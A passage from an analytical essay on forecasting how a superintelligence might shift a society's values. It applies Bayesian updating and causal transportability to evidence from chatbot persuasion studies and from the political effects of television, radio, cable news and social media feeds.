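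Using varied methods usually gives a hypothesis more support than repeating one method. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider a possible exception, a drug study whose sponsor biases it towards positive results. If the sponsored study always detects a real benefit and seldom reports a false one, repeating it can be more informative than switching to an unbiased study that often misses real benefits. A new result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given everything already known.

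By that standard, another experiment on whether people borrow words from chatbots would add little to the forecast. Research into whether a model's preferences persist adds more, because it tests a different step in the argument. For example, the finding that models' choices vary with the writing task counts against the hypothesis, even if chatbots strongly influence their users.

### When an effect carries over to a new setting

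To apply Bayes' rule, forecasters must judge how closely today's results are connected to a future system. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect measured by experiment in one setting is transportable, meaning that researchers can calculate it for another setting where they have only observed people. The calculation uses the experiment and observations of both settings, and it depends on assumptions about which causal mechanisms differ between them.

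Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers only need to change the weights:

- effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

The same method works for chatbot experiments. Suppose a conversation moves people with weak views by 4 points and people with strong views by 1 point. If half the participants have weak views, the average effect in the experiment is 2.5 points. If only a fifth of ordinary users have weak views, the average effect outside the experiment should be 1.6 points.

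Adjusting for the wrong difference can make the estimate worse. In a second example, nobody has recorded people's ages, but language skills differ between the cities and are related to age. The result from Los Angeles needs adjusting if skills differ because ages differ, but not if they differ only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier in life. The same data could fit both explanations, so researchers need evidence beyond the statistics about why the cities differ.

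Doctors sometimes use a treatment's effect on a quick measure, such as cholesterol, to predict its effect on a slower outcome, such as heart disease. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that once cholesterol is a recognised predictor, companies will sell products that lower it directly. Those products change cholesterol levels in the population, so researchers have to recalculate the effect of the original treatment. Similarly, a company could train its chatbot to give neutral answers to a well-known political questionnaire, and the chatbot might still influence its users as much as before.

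To keep track of such differences, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means claiming that it is the same in both. If every mechanism needs a mark, we can learn nothing about the new setting from the experiment. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim 2013) describes the task as deciding whether "commonalities override differences".

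For a superintelligence, at least four parts of the diagram need a mark:

- Model: to carry a result over, we would need to know which dispositions survive changes in training data, methods and capability.
- Users: this is the easiest difference to adjust for, because researchers can measure effects separately for people of different ages, opinions and levels of interest. But trust in a superintelligence would partly depend on how well it had performed, so it would be a result of using the system as well as a trait that users brought to it.
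- Channel: a chatbot experiment assigns people to a conversation. Changing the weights can't turn its result into an estimate of what happens when an AI writes a school curriculum or manages a budget, because nobody in the experiment faced those things.
- Institutions: a result from a country with free elections and competing assistants may not apply to one where an unelected government runs the only assistant.

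The formula for New York also requires data from New York, but nobody can observe the users of a superintelligence, so a forecaster has to guess who they will be and how they will use it. The results most likely to carry over are narrow ones about people, such as their tendency to change a decision when someone mentions a consideration they had neglected, because people's psychology will probably change more slowly than AI does.

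### Television as a test of the method

We can check this kind of reasoning against the history of television, where the outcome is known. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) quotes American observers of the 1950s and early 1960s who expected television to broaden democracy and give people a clearer understanding of politics. By 1960, 87 per cent of American households had a television and watched it for an average of five and a half hours a day, and voter turnout then fell sharply.

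Television reached different parts of the United States at different times, partly because of the Second World War and a freeze on new licences that began in 1948. Gentzkow used these differences in timing to separate the effect of television on turnout from the effects of other changes. He estimates that television reduced turnout in midterm congressional elections by 2 per cent per decade, which would explain about half of the decline. The effect in presidential years was smaller and not statistically significant. Television probably reduced turnout because people switched to it from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news, especially about local contests.

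Early audience figures would have been a poor guide to this outcome. They correctly showed that television reached nearly everyone, but a large audience was about equally likely whether turnout was going to rise or fall, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. A laboratory experiment might also have misled forecasters, because people who watched a political broadcast would probably have learned something from it, and the experiment would not have measured what they missed by not reading a newspaper that evening.

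A better clue was available in 1952, when a national survey asked people to name the candidates in that year's elections. Half a century later, Gentzkow compared the counties and found that people in those with television were less able to name the candidates, especially for Congress.

The American result did not carry over to Norway. Sorensen's *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) found that as public television spread across Norway in the 1960s and 1970s, it quickly became a major source of political information, and turnout rose modestly. BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017) explains that the United States left television to commercial companies, while most European governments provided it as a public service.

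Norway allowed commercial cable television after 1981. Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018) found in *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy* that this time turnout in local elections fell where more people had cable. People in those areas also encountered less political information. So television's effect on turnout reversed within one country when a different kind of broadcaster arrived.

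A narrower result does seem to carry over: people vote more when a medium gives them more political information and less when it displaces that information. Newspapers fit this pattern too. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* estimates that an additional American newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram, the type of broadcaster and the media it replaced would need marks, while the link from information to voting might not. This is much easier to see in hindsight, and a forecaster in 1950 could have left the wrong link unmarked.

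Television had no dispositions, so this history tests the method and not the hypothesis about superintelligence. But it does support a high value for the second probability in the Bayesian calculation, because American television still changed politics in a way that neither viewers nor owners had asked for.

### Separate forecasts for size, direction and persistence

The same evidence can support one part of a forecast and count against another. Suppose the hypothesis is true and a superintelligence shifts a society's values. The table shows how a finding from today's models would change the probability of three more specific claims about that shift, using Bayes' rule and a starting probability of 40 per cent for each claim. These probabilities are illustrative too.

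| Claim about the shift | Finding today | Probability of the finding if the claim is true | If it is false | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: it exceeds 10 points | AI told to persuade people outperforms human experts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 47% |
| Direction: it goes to the political left | Most models lean left of American voters | 0.75 | 0.7 | 42% |
| Persistence: most of it remains 20 years after people stop using the system | The effects of one conversation mostly fade within months | 0.6 | 0.75 | 35% |

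An early measurement of an effect's size can be accurate and still go out of date. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2006), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared American towns that had Fox News on cable by 2000 with towns that didn't. The channel raised the Republican vote in a town by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which implies that it persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the effect with new data, but found that the political slants of cable channels moved further apart between 2000 and 2012. Using the 2000 estimate to predict the effect of cable news in 2012 would have meant assuming that the channels hadn't changed.

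The direction of influence can change even faster, because it depends on who controls the medium. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that radio slowed the growth of Nazi support while the Weimar government was broadcasting news in its own favour. After Hitler became chancellor, radio carried Nazi propaganda and increased the party's support in the last competitive election, in March 1933. A forecast based on radio's effect in 1932 would have got the direction wrong. The influence of a superintelligence with its own dispositions might depend less on its owner than radio's did.

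A medium's slant may also have no effect on how people vote. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* found no evidence that partisan newspapers changed parties' vote shares, although Fox News did.

Persistence is the easiest of the three to misjudge, as research on social media feeds shows. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithm that selects posts on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, and users' political attitudes did not detectably change. This result could easily be mistaken for proof that such algorithms have no political effect.

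For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching existing users of the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

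The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was removed. An experiment that only removed the algorithm would have missed its influence because that influence lasted. Researchers could make the same mistake with chatbots if they took an assistant away from people who had used it for years, saw no change in their opinions, and concluded that it had never influenced them.

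The two probabilities for persistence in the table are fairly close together because trials that follow people after one conversation show how quickly the effect of a single exposure fades, but can't show what happens when an assistant changes which sources people read or whom they trust. Deeper attitudes may also change more slowly than these studies can detect. The X experiment found no effect on people's party identity, and a summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that such identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.
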